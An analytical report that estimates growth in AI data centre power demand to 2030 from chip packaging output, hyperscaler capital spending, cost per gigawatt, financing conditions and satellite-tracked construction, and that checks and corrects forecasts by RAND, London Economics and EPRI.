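Power demand grows faster than the number of chips when each new chip needs more watts. Replacing an H100 with a B300 doubles the power without adding a chip. The power demand of Google's TPU shipments also grew faster than the number of TPUs between 2025 and 2026. The reverse happens when buyers turn to chips with lower power ratings, such as the H20s that Nvidia sold in 2024.

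The number of packaging wafers is a steadier guide, because chips that need more power also tend to be larger. A Blackwell chip has two processor dies where a Hopper chip has one, so about half as many fit on a wafer. The table below uses de Vries-Gao's yields for the older chips and Morgan Stanley's estimate of 14 chips per wafer for Blackwell.

| Chip | Rated power per chip (W) | Chips per packaging wafer | Rated power per wafer (kW) |
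|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 400 | 28 | 11 |
| Nvidia H100 | 700 | 29 | 20 |
| Nvidia B200 | 1,200 | 14 | 17 |
| Nvidia B300 | 1,400 | 14 | 20 |
| AMD MI300X | 750 | 12 | 9 |

Power per chip doubled between the H100 and the B300, but power per wafer stayed the same. Power per wafer has also been steady across the whole market. If TSMC's capacity rose evenly between Epoch AI's year-end figures, TSMC packaged around 310,000 wafers in 2024 and 645,000 in 2025. The chips sold in those years had a total rated power of 3.9 GW and 7.5 GW respectively, or about 12 kW per wafer in both years. This is lower than the figure for Nvidia's chips alone because AMD's chips, and apparently custom chips, need less power per wafer, and because some packaged chips were still in stock at the end of each year.

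With an overhead multiplier of 2.5, each packaging wafer supports about 30 kW of data centre capacity. The 70,000 wafers a month that TSMC could package at the end of 2025 would therefore support 25 GW of new capacity a year, compared with about 19 GW added in 2025. So additions could have grown by about a third in 2026 even if TSMC had installed no more packaging equipment, provided memory makers kept up.

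The IEA reports that the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025 and will rise another fourfold by 2027. These figures can't be used in this calculation because much of the increase comes from fitting more chips into each rack, which concentrates power demand without adding to the total.

### How fast output could grow

The most widely used range for growth in chip output comes from Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (Sevilla et al., 2024), which projected growth of 30% to 100% a year until 2030. The range is based mainly on packaging capacity, which TSMC planned to expand by 60% a year after recent increases of 30% to 100%. For memory, SK Hynix expected demand to grow 60% a year, while one analyst firm expected output to grow 45%.

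The chip companies' own forecasts fell towards the lower end. TSMC expected demand for AI servers to grow 50% a year. The analysis reduces this to about 35% growth in the number of chips, because part of the increase would come from higher prices. The same adjustment lowers AMD's forecast from 70% to about 60%.

Later forecasters borrowed the range of 30% to 100%. EPRI's projection from chip production uses 70%, slightly above the midpoint. *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, repeats the full range and cautions that the upper end requires every stage of production, from wafers to packaging, to expand smoothly.

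So far growth has been at or above the upper end of the range. TSMC's packaging capacity grew about 2.6x during 2024 and 1.9x during 2025, and the rated power of chips sold also grew 1.9x in 2025. TSMC has also raised its forecasts. During 2025 it expected AI chip revenue to grow by around 45% a year. By January 2026 it expected annual growth in the mid-to-high 50s percent for 2024 to 2029, according to MarketBeat's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). At that time TSMC expected its total revenue to grow about 30% in 2026, and in July it raised this forecast to just over 40%.

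According to StatementDog's summary, packaging was just over 10% of TSMC's revenue in 2025 and will rise to a low-teens percentage in 2026. If total revenue grows 1.4x in 2026, packaging revenue would grow roughly 1.6x to 1.7x. Revenue also reflects price changes and some packaging for other products, so the number of AI chips could grow faster or slower. Still, the estimate suggests that output is growing somewhat more slowly in 2026 than in 2025, at close to the 70% that EPRI assumed.

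### RAND's projection of 327 GW

RAND's *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need*, published in January 2025, extends growth in the supply of AI chips to 2030. According to a newsletter summary of the paper, capacity would grow by 10 GW in 2025. Adding this to the starting point of 10.7 GW gives 20.7 GW, close to ITU's figure of 21 GW. The projection then reaches 68 GW in 2027 and up to 327 GW in 2030.

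The growth in total power implied by RAND's figures slows from 1.9x in 2025 to 1.7x a year after 2027. Growth would slow in this way if annual additions grew at a constant rate. Additions that start at 10 GW in 2025 and grow 70% a year produce totals of 67 GW at the end of 2027 and 341 GW at the end of 2030, both within 5% of RAND's figures. RAND's projection is therefore roughly what the middle of Epoch AI's range would give if the power needed per chip stayed constant.

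RAND's figure for 2025 was well below the 30 to 32 GW later counted from chip sales, because additions that year were nearly twice the 10 GW it expected.

The figure for 2027 now looks low too. Even if companies bought only as many chips in each of 2026 and 2027 as they did in 2025, the total would reach 70 GW by the end of 2027. Reaching RAND's 327 GW for 2030 would require annual additions to grow, but only by a factor of about 1.4 a year from their 2025 level.

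### Whether chip supply caps power forecasts

Some analysts have used chip supply to argue that power forecasts are too high. The consultancy London Economics International makes the most detailed case in *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025). It wrote the report for the Southern Environmental Law Center, a US group concerned that households would pay for power plants that data centres never use.

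London Economics worked backwards from electricity demand to chips. It first added up data centre forecasts from grid operators and utilities that cover 77% of the US power system, using the low case where there was more than one case. In these forecasts, data centre demand grows by 57 GW between 2025 and 2030. London Economics then estimated that each AI chip, with its share of other equipment, needs about 1,500 W in 2025 and 1,750 W by 2030. The forecast growth would require an average of 5.8 million new chips a year in the United States.

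London Economics estimated world supply from the 3.85 million data centre chips that Nvidia, AMD and Intel shipped in 2023. It assumed that shipments would grow by an average of 10.7% a year, to 7.9 million in 2030. At that rate, all the chips made from 2025 to 2030 could support only 63 GW. Meeting the US forecasts would take 90% of those chips, although the US accounts for slightly less than half of world demand.

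London Economics' growth assumption was badly wrong because it took its rates from forecasts for the whole semiconductor industry. It considered those rates generous, since semiconductor output had grown 6.1% a year over the previous decade. But AI chips used only about an eighth of advanced processor wafers in 2025, so their output could grow much faster than the industry's by taking wafers from other products. The packaging capacity AI chips depend on nearly doubled that year.

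London Economics assumed far too little growth in chip supply, but it also started from too high a number. De Vries-Gao's method gives only about 1.7 million Nvidia and AMD chips with advanced packaging in 2023. London Economics' starting figure of 3.85 million probably includes many smaller chips that need far less than 1,500 W.

Actual sales suggest that the 90% figure is much too high. London Economics' numbers imply enough chips for about 7.7 GW worldwide in 2025, but the chips sold that year needed about 19 GW. If output stayed at that level until 2030, six years of production would support 114 GW. The US forecasts would require half of that, which is close to the country's existing share, or 60% with an overhead multiplier of 2.1. If output grew by 30% a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, the forecasts would require less than a quarter. They may still be inflated for other reasons,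 such as developers requesting power for the same project in several places.

The method is sound and can be used to identify overambitious construction schedules. Goldman Sachs reports that US data centres added 8.5 GW of capacity in 2025 and that developers have scheduled 13.6 GW for 2026 and 36.3 GW for 2027. If AI chip output grows 1.3x a year, global production in 2027 would support only 32 GW, less than the US schedule for that year. At 1.7x a year, it would support 55 GW, and the US schedule would need two thirds of that. Some of the new buildings will hold ordinary servers, but the 2027 schedule looks doubtful unless chip output keeps growing quickly.

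Over a longer period, the supply of advanced wafers is a more serious limit. London Economics found that rated power per square millimetre of chip rose only about 3% a year between 2016 and 2024, so adding power mostly requires producing more chip area. In 2024, Epoch AI expected output of advanced wafers to grow 5% to 20% a year. The table below starts from 32 GW at the end of 2025, with 19 GW added that year, and ignores retirements. The last column assumes that AI chips used 12% of advanced wafers in 2025, that power per wafer stays constant and that wafer output grows 20% a year.

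| Growth in annual additions | Total AI capacity, end of 2027 (GW) | Total AI capacity, end of 2030 (GW) | Average growth of the total | Share of advanced wafers needed in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 127 | 1.3x a year | 5% |
| 1.3x a year | 89 | 255 | 1.5x a year | 18% |
| 1.7x a year | 119 | 640 | 1.8x a year | 68% |
| 2x a year | 146 | 1,210 | 2.1x a year | 154% |

Epoch AI's range of 30% to 100% annual growth in chip output thus implies that total power would grow by almost the same 1.5x to 2x a year that other methods give. The lower end would need less than a fifth of the world's advanced wafers. Growth of 1.7x a year would need most of them, which is conceivable, since Apple alone took about 90% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2023. If additions doubled every year, however, AI chips would need over 90% of advanced wafers by 2029 and more than the entire supply in 2030.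 Epoch AI thought wafer output could grow by 27% a year if TSMC increased its capital spending by 50% a year, but even then AI would need more wafers in 2030 than the factories could make.

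## Projecting from hyperscaler capital spending

Factory output limits how many AI chips companies can buy, and budgets determine how many they do buy. Most of the money comes from the hyperscalers, the few companies that own computing at the largest scale: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and, in some counts, Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that these five held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. They publish their capital expenditure (capex), meaning spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment, every quarter. The largest also tell investors roughly how much they plan to spend in the year ahead. Converting that spending into power takes a single division:

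data centre capacity added = AI capex ÷ cost per gigawatt

Both numbers on the right are uncertain, because companies don't disclose how much of their capex is for AI and the cost of a gigawatt changes with the price of chips.

### From $371 billion to 10 gigawatts

To convert spending into power, the white paper starts with a Bloomberg report that hyperscalers would invest up to $371 billion in AI data centres in 2025. EPRI assumes that half of this pays for chips, and rounds the result up to about $200 billion. Nvidia's B200 chips cost $30,000 to $40,000 each, so the money would buy around 5 million of them. They would need 10 GW at close to 2,000 W each, which implies a cost of $37 billion per GW.

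The range of chip prices alone makes this estimate uncertain. Half of $371 billion, unrounded, would buy 4.6 million chips at the highest price or 6.2 million at the lowest, which would need 9 to 12 GW.

Two other inputs are doubtful, but the errors partly cancel. The investment research firm Bernstein estimated that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, with its share of the building, cost about $5.9 million. At $35,000 each, the chips would be 43% of that, not the assumed half. The assumed 2,000 W per chip is also too low, because Epoch AI's database lists the chip at 1,200 W, and an overhead multiplier of 2 to 2.5 raises that to between 2,400 and 3,000 W. With both changes, $371 billion buys 11 to 14 GW.

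### What a gigawatt costs

Other estimates from 2025 are mostly a little below EPRI's $37 billion. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) gives a September 2025 figure of $25 billion to $30 billion for an inference data centre, excluding the cost of custom chips. Bernstein's estimate was about $35 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Nvidia had told investors $50 billion to $60 billion, which Bernstein thought reflected later, more expensive chips.

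Actual spending gives similar results. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 GW of capacity and cost $35 billion. Amazon says that its cloud division, AWS, added 3.9 GW in 2025, when the whole company's capex was $128 billion (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). According to BTW Media, Microsoft added about 1 GW and spent $41 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Dividing company-wide spending by added capacity gives only a rough cost per gigawatt, because the spending includes buildings that will open later and not all of the capacity is for AI.

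Costs have risen in 2026. A Bernstein report from June puts the cost per GW at $47.3 billion for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next system, and $40.5 billion for Blackwell, according to 卜's summary in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. The Rubin estimate combines 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each with about $15 billion for land, buildings, and electrical and mechanical equipment.

| Basis | Date | Cost per GW ($ billion) |
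|---|---|---|
| S&P Global, inference data centre | September 2025 | 25–30 |
| New Carlisle data centre | – | 32 |
| Amazon's capex divided by capacity added | 2025 | 33 |
| Bernstein, Blackwell | Autumn 2025 | 35 |
| EPRI's conversion | August 2025 | 37 |
| Bernstein, Blackwell | June 2026 | 40.5 |
| Microsoft's capex divided by capacity added | Second quarter of 2026 | 41 |
| Bernstein, Vera Rubin | June 2026 | 47 |
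| Nvidia | 2025 | 50–60 |

Some of the differences come from what analysts mean by a gigawatt. Bernstein's June figures are per gigawatt of total site power, of which the racks use 78%. Epoch AI's cost model is for 1 GW of computing equipment, which needs about 1.14 GW at the site. The same data centre costs more per gigawatt of equipment than per gigawatt of total power.

The chip count provides a check on the conversion from spending to power. The five hyperscalers' capex was nearly $500 billion in 2025, which would buy 13.5 GW at $37 billion per GW. Chips sold worldwide that year needed about 19 GW, so the hyperscalers would have bought 71% of the total, exactly their share of the world's AI computing power. The inputs are too uncertain to expect such a close match, because some of the $500 billion was not for AI and the 19 GW depends on an overhead multiplier of 2.5. Still, a cost of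 $30 billion to $40 billion per GW was about right for 2025.

### Whether a dollar keeps buying the same power

To project capacity to 2030, EPRI assumes that the power a dollar buys will stay about the same. This may seem odd, since chips improve so quickly. But a new chip does more computing both per watt and per dollar, and the two improvements have opposite effects on the power a dollar buys:

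growth in watts per dollar = growth in computing per dollar ÷ growth in computing per watt

If performance per dollar and performance per watt improve at the same rate, $1 million of new chips does more computation than $1 million of old ones but draws the same power. EPRI estimates that performance per dollar improves by 30% a year and performance per watt by 40%, and says the two effects roughly cancel out.

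The two rates nearly cancel out over one year, but 1.3 divided by 1.4 is 0.93, so watts per dollar would fall by 7% a year. After five years, a dollar would buy 31% less power, and the cost of a gigawatt would rise from $37 billion to $54 billion. The actual increase should be smaller, because these rates describe chips, which account for only half the spending. The other half goes to things like buildings and cooling, whose cost depends mainly on how much power they handle. If only the chip half became more expensive, a gigawatt would cost about $45 billion after five years.

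The result is also sensitive to the efficiency figure. Computing per watt improved by only about 28% a year for the chips sold between 2022 and 2025. With that rate instead of 40%, watts per dollar would rise slightly.

Synergy Research Group found that the capacity hyperscalers add each quarter rose about 170% over three years, comparable to the rise in their total capex, according to Channel Dive. The rated power of AI chips sold grew 1.9x in 2025, while the capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft grew 1.66x. This could be because a growing share of capex is going to AI.

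In 2026 the premise has started to fail, mainly because of the memory shortage. In July, Amazon raised its planned capex for the year from $200 billion to $220 billion, which chief executive Andy Jassy attributed to higher memory costs (Fortune, 2026). Its target for power capacity didn't change, according to Fierce Network's *Amazon's AI infrastructure bill just got $20B bigger*. Amazon is therefore paying 10% more for the same number of gigawatts. The increase came halfway through the year, so the price of what it still had to buy probably rose by more than 10%.

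In Bernstein's cost breakdown, memory and storage account for $3.2 million of the $9.1 million cost of a Rubin rack. At historical prices, they would cost about $2 million. Bernstein expects the price of high-bandwidth memory to roughly triple by 2027, from about $17 to $53 per gigabyte. The extra $1.2 million per rack adds over $4 billion per GW, more than half of the difference in cost per GW between Rubin and Blackwell.

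Nvidia's customers will soon pay more for both generations. *英伟达AI服务器将涨价15%！1GW数据中心成本激增50亿美元* (衡宇, 2026) relays reports by Bloomberg and The Information that some server prices will rise about 17% from early 2027, adding at least $5 billion to the cost of each GW of data centre capacity. Bernstein already assumed higher memory prices in its estimate, so the two increases overlap and shouldn't be added together.

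Changes in chip makers' profit margins could raise or lower costs. If chips are half the cost of a data centre and their price fell by a third, the same budget would buy 20% more gigawatts. Price competition could cause such a fall, as could hyperscalers replacing Nvidia's chips with their own designs. Power demand would then rise without any increase in capex, whereas higher margins would mean a given budget buys less power.

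A moderate assumption is that the cost of a gigawatt rises by about 8% a year. This matches Bernstein's 17% increase from Blackwell to Rubin if generations are two years apart. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, measured 5.4 times the performance per megawatt and 5 times the performance per dollar, which implies that the cost per megawatt rises by only 8% over the whole generation. However, their figure is for total cost of ownership, which includes running costs as well as the purchase price.

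### Why 40% more spending is not 40% more capacity

Capital spending pays for new capacity, so 40% growth in spending matches 40% growth in total capacity only if the additions equal 40% of existing capacity. With 10 GW installed, the additions would have to be 4 GW, but by EPRI's own conversion, spending in 2025 paid for 10 GW of new capacity.

The table below starts from 10 GW installed and 10 GW added in the first year. Additions then grow by 40% a year, and no chips are retired.

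| Year | Added (GW) | Installed at year-end (GW) | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 100% |
| 2 | 14 | 34 | 70% |
| 3 | 20 | 54 | 58% |
| 4 | 27 | 81 | 51% |
| 5 | 38 | 119 | 47% |
| 6 | 54 | 173 | 45% |
| 10 | 207 | 708 | 41% |

The total takes about a decade to slow to the growth rate of spending.

A footnote in the white paper describes how EPRI calculated the projection of 100 GW for 2030. The method starts with 10 GW, adds 14 GW in 2025, and continues "through the end of 2029". Growing the additions by 40% each year gives:

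10 + 14 + 19.6 + 27.4 + 38.4 + 53.8 = 163 GW

The white paper's stated method gives 163 GW, not the published 100 GW. Stopping a year earlier, at the end of 2028, gives 109 GW, which may be where the published figure came from. Using 10 GW for 2025, as the conversion from $371 billion suggests, gives the 119 GW in the table above. If there is also a six-month delay between spending and operation, the result is about 102 GW. The projection of 100 GW is reasonable, but the footnote doesn't describe a calculation that produces it.

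Correcting the error would raise the projection from 40% spending growth from 100 GW, the second lowest of EPRI's four projections, to 163 GW, the highest, with the total growing 1.75x a year. The same method gives about 65 GW for Bloomberg Intelligence's 5% spending forecast, close to the published 60 GW. The choice between the two spending forecasts therefore affects the projection much more than the white paper's table shows.

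Additions can also grow faster than the total when the existing base is large. Amazon expects AWS to double its power capacity from its 2025 level by the end of 2027, which is growth of 1.4x a year, yet its capex is rising by 72% in 2026. AWS already had many data centres for ordinary cloud computing, so its total capacity grows more slowly even when the additions are very large.

### What happened to the 40% and 5% forecasts

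Hyperscalers have outspent both forecasts. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* estimates that the capex of the five companies, including equipment acquired through finance leases, has grown 72% a year since GPT-4's release in early 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 66% to 78%. The trend's projection for the next quarter, the first of 2026, was $155.1 billion, close to the actual $156.1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

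EPRI based its 40% figure on the plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which expected at the start of 2025 to spend just over $320 billion that year. They spent $416 billion, up 66% from 2024, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*.

Spending has since grown faster. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) calculates that the same four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their guidance for the full year totals $720 billion to $740 billion, made up of $220 billion from Amazon, $195 billion to $205 billion from Alphabet, $170 billion from Microsoft and $135 billion to $145 billion from Meta. That would be 73% to 78% more than in 2025. The companies have raised their combined guidance from about $640 billion in January, partly because of memory prices.

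Bloomberg Intelligence's forecast that AI capex would grow from $371 billion in 2025 to $525 billion in 2032 proved too low within a year. Even if only three quarters of the four companies' 2026 capex is for AI, they will pass the 2032 figure six years early. Projecting growth of 40% a year from $371 billion would have given about $520 billion for 2026, which also now looks low.

Forecasts for 2027 differ in how much growth will slow. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion, an increase of 35% to 39%. TrendForce, a market research firm, expects nine American and Chinese companies to spend over $1.5 trillion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. That would be an increase of 60%, up from the 50% TrendForce had earlier expected. TrendForce expects the nine companies' spending to rise 106% in 2026, to $957 billion, which implies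 only $465 billion in 2025. Epoch AI counts more than that for five of the nine, so the two firms must define capex differently, which makes TrendForce's growth rates hard to compare with the others.

If worldwide AI spending grows by 75% in 2026 and a gigawatt costs 10% more, companies will add about 30 GW, compared with 19 GW in 2025. The total would reach 62 GW, or 1.9 times the 32 GW at the end of 2025. This is slightly below the 2.1 times projected from the trend in chip sales.

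The next table repeats EPRI's calculation to 2030 with the newer starting figures of 32 GW installed and 19 GW added in 2025. It again ignores retirements. The average growth of the total is in brackets.

| Growth in AI spending from 2025 | Total at end of 2030, constant cost per GW | Total at end of 2030, cost per GW rising 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 142 GW (1.35x a year) | 119 GW (1.3x a year) |
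| 40% a year | 323 GW (1.6x a year) | 253 GW (1.5x a year) |
| 70% a year | 641 GW (1.8x a year) | 483 GW (1.7x a year) |

The 40% and 70% cases both give growth within the usual range of 1.5x to 2x a year. Rising costs reduce the 2030 total by about a fifth to a quarter in those cases, but lower average growth by only about 0.1x a year.

### What company accounts include and leave out

Some capex has nothing to do with AI. Amazon's $220 billion includes spending on robots and satellites. AWS accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter of 2026, and the remaining $28 billion was about 13% of the four companies' total. AWS, Microsoft and Google still buy ordinary servers too. A constant non-AI share would not affect growth rates, but if that share is shrinking, AI spending is growing faster than total capex.

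Leases have the opposite effect, because a hyperscaler that rents a finished data centre gains capacity that its capex doesn't show. Epoch AI's measure includes finance leases, which work much like buying equipment on credit, but leaves out operating leases, which are closer to ordinary rent. Meta, for example, will pay 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas and lease them once they are ready, so the other $33 billion is someone else's capex. Alphabet has $152 billion in leases that have not begun and similar obligations, according to Fitzgerald. The measure also leaves out cloud companies outside the big five, such as CoreWeave.

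Companies can pay for data centre capacity long before it starts running. In the third quarter of 2026, about 35% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure went to data centres and 65% to servers and networking equipment. A server can be running within months of delivery, while a new building may hold no chips for a year or more. When budgets grow this fast, dividing one year's capex by the cost per gigawatt overstates the capacity that starts running that year.

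Companies sometimes receive equipment before they pay for it. Epoch AI found from Microsoft's accounts that the company's unpaid bills for property and equipment rose by about $16 billion in the second half of 2025. Microsoft also cut the time from a chip's delivery to its first use by nearly half in its largest regions over the year to June 2026, BTW Media reports. But in October Microsoft cut its 2026 capex guidance by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

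Part of the budget replaces old equipment, and this share is smaller when spending grows faster. If spending on equipment rises 40% a year and equipment lasts six years, replacements eventually take 13% of the budget, because purchases six years earlier were much smaller. If equipment lasts three years, they take 36%. If spending rises only 5% a year, replacing six-year-old equipment eventually takes 75% of the budget, so a lasting slowdown in capex would reduce the growth of capacity much more than the table above shows. Replacement should have only a modest effect before 2030 if chips last six years, because all the chips sold by the end of 2024 account for only 13 GW.

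### Whether the money will last

Until recently, hyperscalers could pay for this expansion from their operating cash flow, the cash a company generates before it invests. That cash flow has grown about 23% a year since 2023, while cash capex has grown about 70% a year. Epoch AI projected from these trends that capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. The projected dates for individual companies ranged from before mid-2026 for Oracle to the third quarter of 2028 for Microsoft.

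Some companies' capex exceeded their operating cash flow earlier than projected. On Epoch AI's trends, Alphabet would have reached that point in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of 2027, but both had negative free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex) in the third quarter of 2026. A European fine and a build-up of chips for sale contributed to Alphabet's shortfall. Amazon's free cash flow over the previous twelve months was minus $42.4 billion, down from $14.8 billion a year earlier, even though its operating cash flow rose 29%, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together still had $62 billion of free cash flow over the year, down 70%.

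The companies can still borrow or sell shares. The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion in equity and that Amazon sold bonds. All five are profitable, and all but Oracle hold large cash reserves.

The best evidence that lenders will support much more building is that they have agreed to finance computing capacity for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which has far weaker finances than the hyperscalers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines these deals. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion programme in November 2025, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Outside investors have since committed nearly $50 billion of debt, much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026. About $34.5 billion is for over 1 GW of Google's TPU systems, which a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic. The other $15.2 billion is for data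 centres with room for 1.43 GW of equipment.

Broadcom, which sells the TPUs, promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the equipment debt if Anthropic stops paying, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. Most of that debt pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion that investors lent without Broadcom's protection pays 8.5%. Broadcom and its partners want to use the same arrangement for more than 20 GW of capacity by 2028. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing.

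This evidence is persuasive for the next year or two but weaker for 2030. Broadcom's guarantee protects lenders best if Anthropic fails while the rest of the AI industry does well. In a general downturn, Broadcom's sales would fall just as lenders called on its guarantees, and the TPUs that secure the loans would lose value too.

Other companies already describe money as the main constraint. The Information, reporting on a panel with executives of the cloud companies CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda, calls capital the primary bottleneck in the expansion of AI. It estimates that meeting a McKinsey projection of 156 GW of data centre demand by 2030 could cost almost $7 trillion. The three cloud companies have less cash than the hyperscalers, so their difficulties suggest that a credit squeeze would affect smaller builders first, but don't show that Amazon or Microsoft will run short.

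Shareholders may become reluctant before lenders do. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% after its October results, wiping out $500 billion of market value. Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled, but total revenue and profit were below analysts' forecasts. S&P Global (2026) argues that investment cycles turn when the return on the next investment no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. That return depends partly on how long the chips stay useful. In Epoch AI's cost model, a gigawatt of equipment costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run, but about $13 billion a year if it lasts only three years.

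Financing looks more likely to hold in 2027. Alphabet and Amazon have both told investors they will spend considerably more than in 2026, and Alphabet has $924 billion of future purchase commitments, which would be hard to cancel quickly. Jassy expects customer demand to exceed Amazon's capacity throughout 2027.

Once capex exceeds operating cash flow, its growth depends increasingly on outside money. If the two are equal in 2026, and capex keeps growing at 40% a year and cash flow at 23%, cash flow will cover 60% of capex in 2030. If capex grows at 70% a year instead, cash flow will cover 27%.

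A complete loss of outside funding would slow the growth of AI capacity but not stop it. If AI spending grew only 23% a year after 2026, in line with hyperscalers' cash flow, and the cost of a gigawatt rose 8% a year, capacity would still grow from 62 GW at the end of 2026 to about 230 GW at the end of 2030. The annual growth factor would fall from about 1.55 in 2027 to 1.4 in 2028 and 1.3 by 2030.

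## Checking the projections against construction and grid supply

Chips need a building and a power supply before they add to demand, so construction sites provide a check on projections based on chip production or data centre spending. Because large data centres take a year or more to build and are hard to hide, forecasters can see much of the capacity due in the next two years while it is under construction.

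### Measuring data centres from satellite images

In September 2026, Epoch AI's site database covered 86 data centres with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power (*AI data centers*). By early December it covered 99 sites with an estimated 46%.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers find most sites through company announcements and local news, then search satellite images for the exact location. Three features distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: large cooling units with fans on top, backup generators and an electrical substation. Free low-resolution images are enough to date land clearing and roofing. Sharper commercial images show how many fans each cooling unit has, which Epoch AI converts into power:

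IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power used by the computing equipment alone. The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The default peak PUE is 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other companies.

At a Google building in Omaha, for example, images show seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The model estimates their cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matches the capacity implied by the water flow in a permit document. Permits also list backup generators, and company statements sometimes give the number of chips. For each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW of total power, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

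The model gives wrong estimates when researchers misidentify the cooling equipment. It first gave 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, far too much for the building's size, because Epoch AI had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling units outside, so the model doesn't cover them. Satellite images also can't show whether the chips inside are running.

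### What the building schedules imply

The database dates each stage of construction at each site, including stages that builders have yet to finish. Globaia (2026) republished the data as of 4 September 2026 and interpolated between the dates, which gives these totals:

| Year | IT power at tracked sites on 1 January (GW) | Added during the year (GW) | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.6x |
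| 2025 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 2.5x |
| 2026 | 7.5 | 11.6 | 2.5x |
| 2027 | 19.1 | 12.3 | 1.6x |
| 2028 | 31.4 | 4.2 | 1.1x |

Growth in the database up to 2026 is probably faster than growth across all AI data centres, because Epoch AI mostly limits the database to sites that opened in 2024 or later. These sites started from almost nothing, while the older data centres it omits already held chips. Growth after 2026 is too low because a site enters the database only once construction has started, and a data centre that opens in 2029 may not break ground until 2027. The apparent slowdown therefore comes mainly from leaving out sites where construction has not started.

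Dividing the tracked capacity by the coverage doesn't give a reliable world total either. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI put the 99 sites at 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of total power. Dividing 20.4 GW by the estimated coverage of 46% gives 44 GW. That is not far below the roughly 50 GW that chip sales would suggest after a three-month installation delay, but the two figures aren't independent because Epoch AI calculates the coverage from its own chip sales data. The coverage estimate also has a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%, which gives a world total of 26 to 68 GW.

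Coverage is also measured as a share of computing power, not electrical power. Large new sites hold newer chips that do more computing per watt, so their share of electrical power is probably lower. The database omits most data centres under about 100 MW, which may grow at a different rate.

The schedule is more useful as a minimum. Sites already under construction in September 2026 should add 12.3 GW of IT power in 2027, or about 16 GW of total power. That is over half of the 30 GW that capital spending implies for the whole world in 2026.

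Some of these sites will open late. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that five US sites would each pass 1 GW of total power between January and July 2026. By the end of November, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Amazon's New Carlisle and probably Abilene had done so. Meta's Prometheus, due in May, had 676 MW of IT power, and Microsoft's site near Atlanta, due in March, had 636 MW. Even at a peak PUE of 1.4, both were below 1 GW of total power. The expected completion of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin has moved from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

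Delays of this kind affect the level of demand more than its growth rate, which falls only while delays are getting longer. If capacity is growing 1.7x a year and every site opens six months late, capacity at any given date is 23% lower but still grows 1.7x a year.

### How announced projects become 380 to 790 TWh

EPRI's February 2026 scenarios cover all US data centres, including those that do ordinary computing or mine cryptocurrency. EPRI sorts projects by how far they have progressed and assumes that a certain share of each group will be operating by 2030. The completion rates below come from EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026).

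| Scenario | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Share of US electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Most | 25% | – | 9% |
| Medium | All | 75% | 10% | 13% |
| High | All | All | 30% | 17% |

*Powering Intelligence*, by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, projects that at these rates nominal IT capacity will grow from 35–44 GW in 2024 to 56–132 GW in 2030. Electricity use will grow from 177–192 TWh to 380–790 TWh over the same period.

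Together these figures imply a load factor of about 0.77 in the low scenario and 0.68 in the high one. The energy includes cooling, so the computing equipment would average less, about 65% and 57% of its capacity if PUE is 1.2. The high scenario probably has the lower load factor because more of its data centres would be new and still filling up in 2030. Completion rates affect the result much more than load factors do, since capacity differs by a factor of 2.4 between the scenarios.

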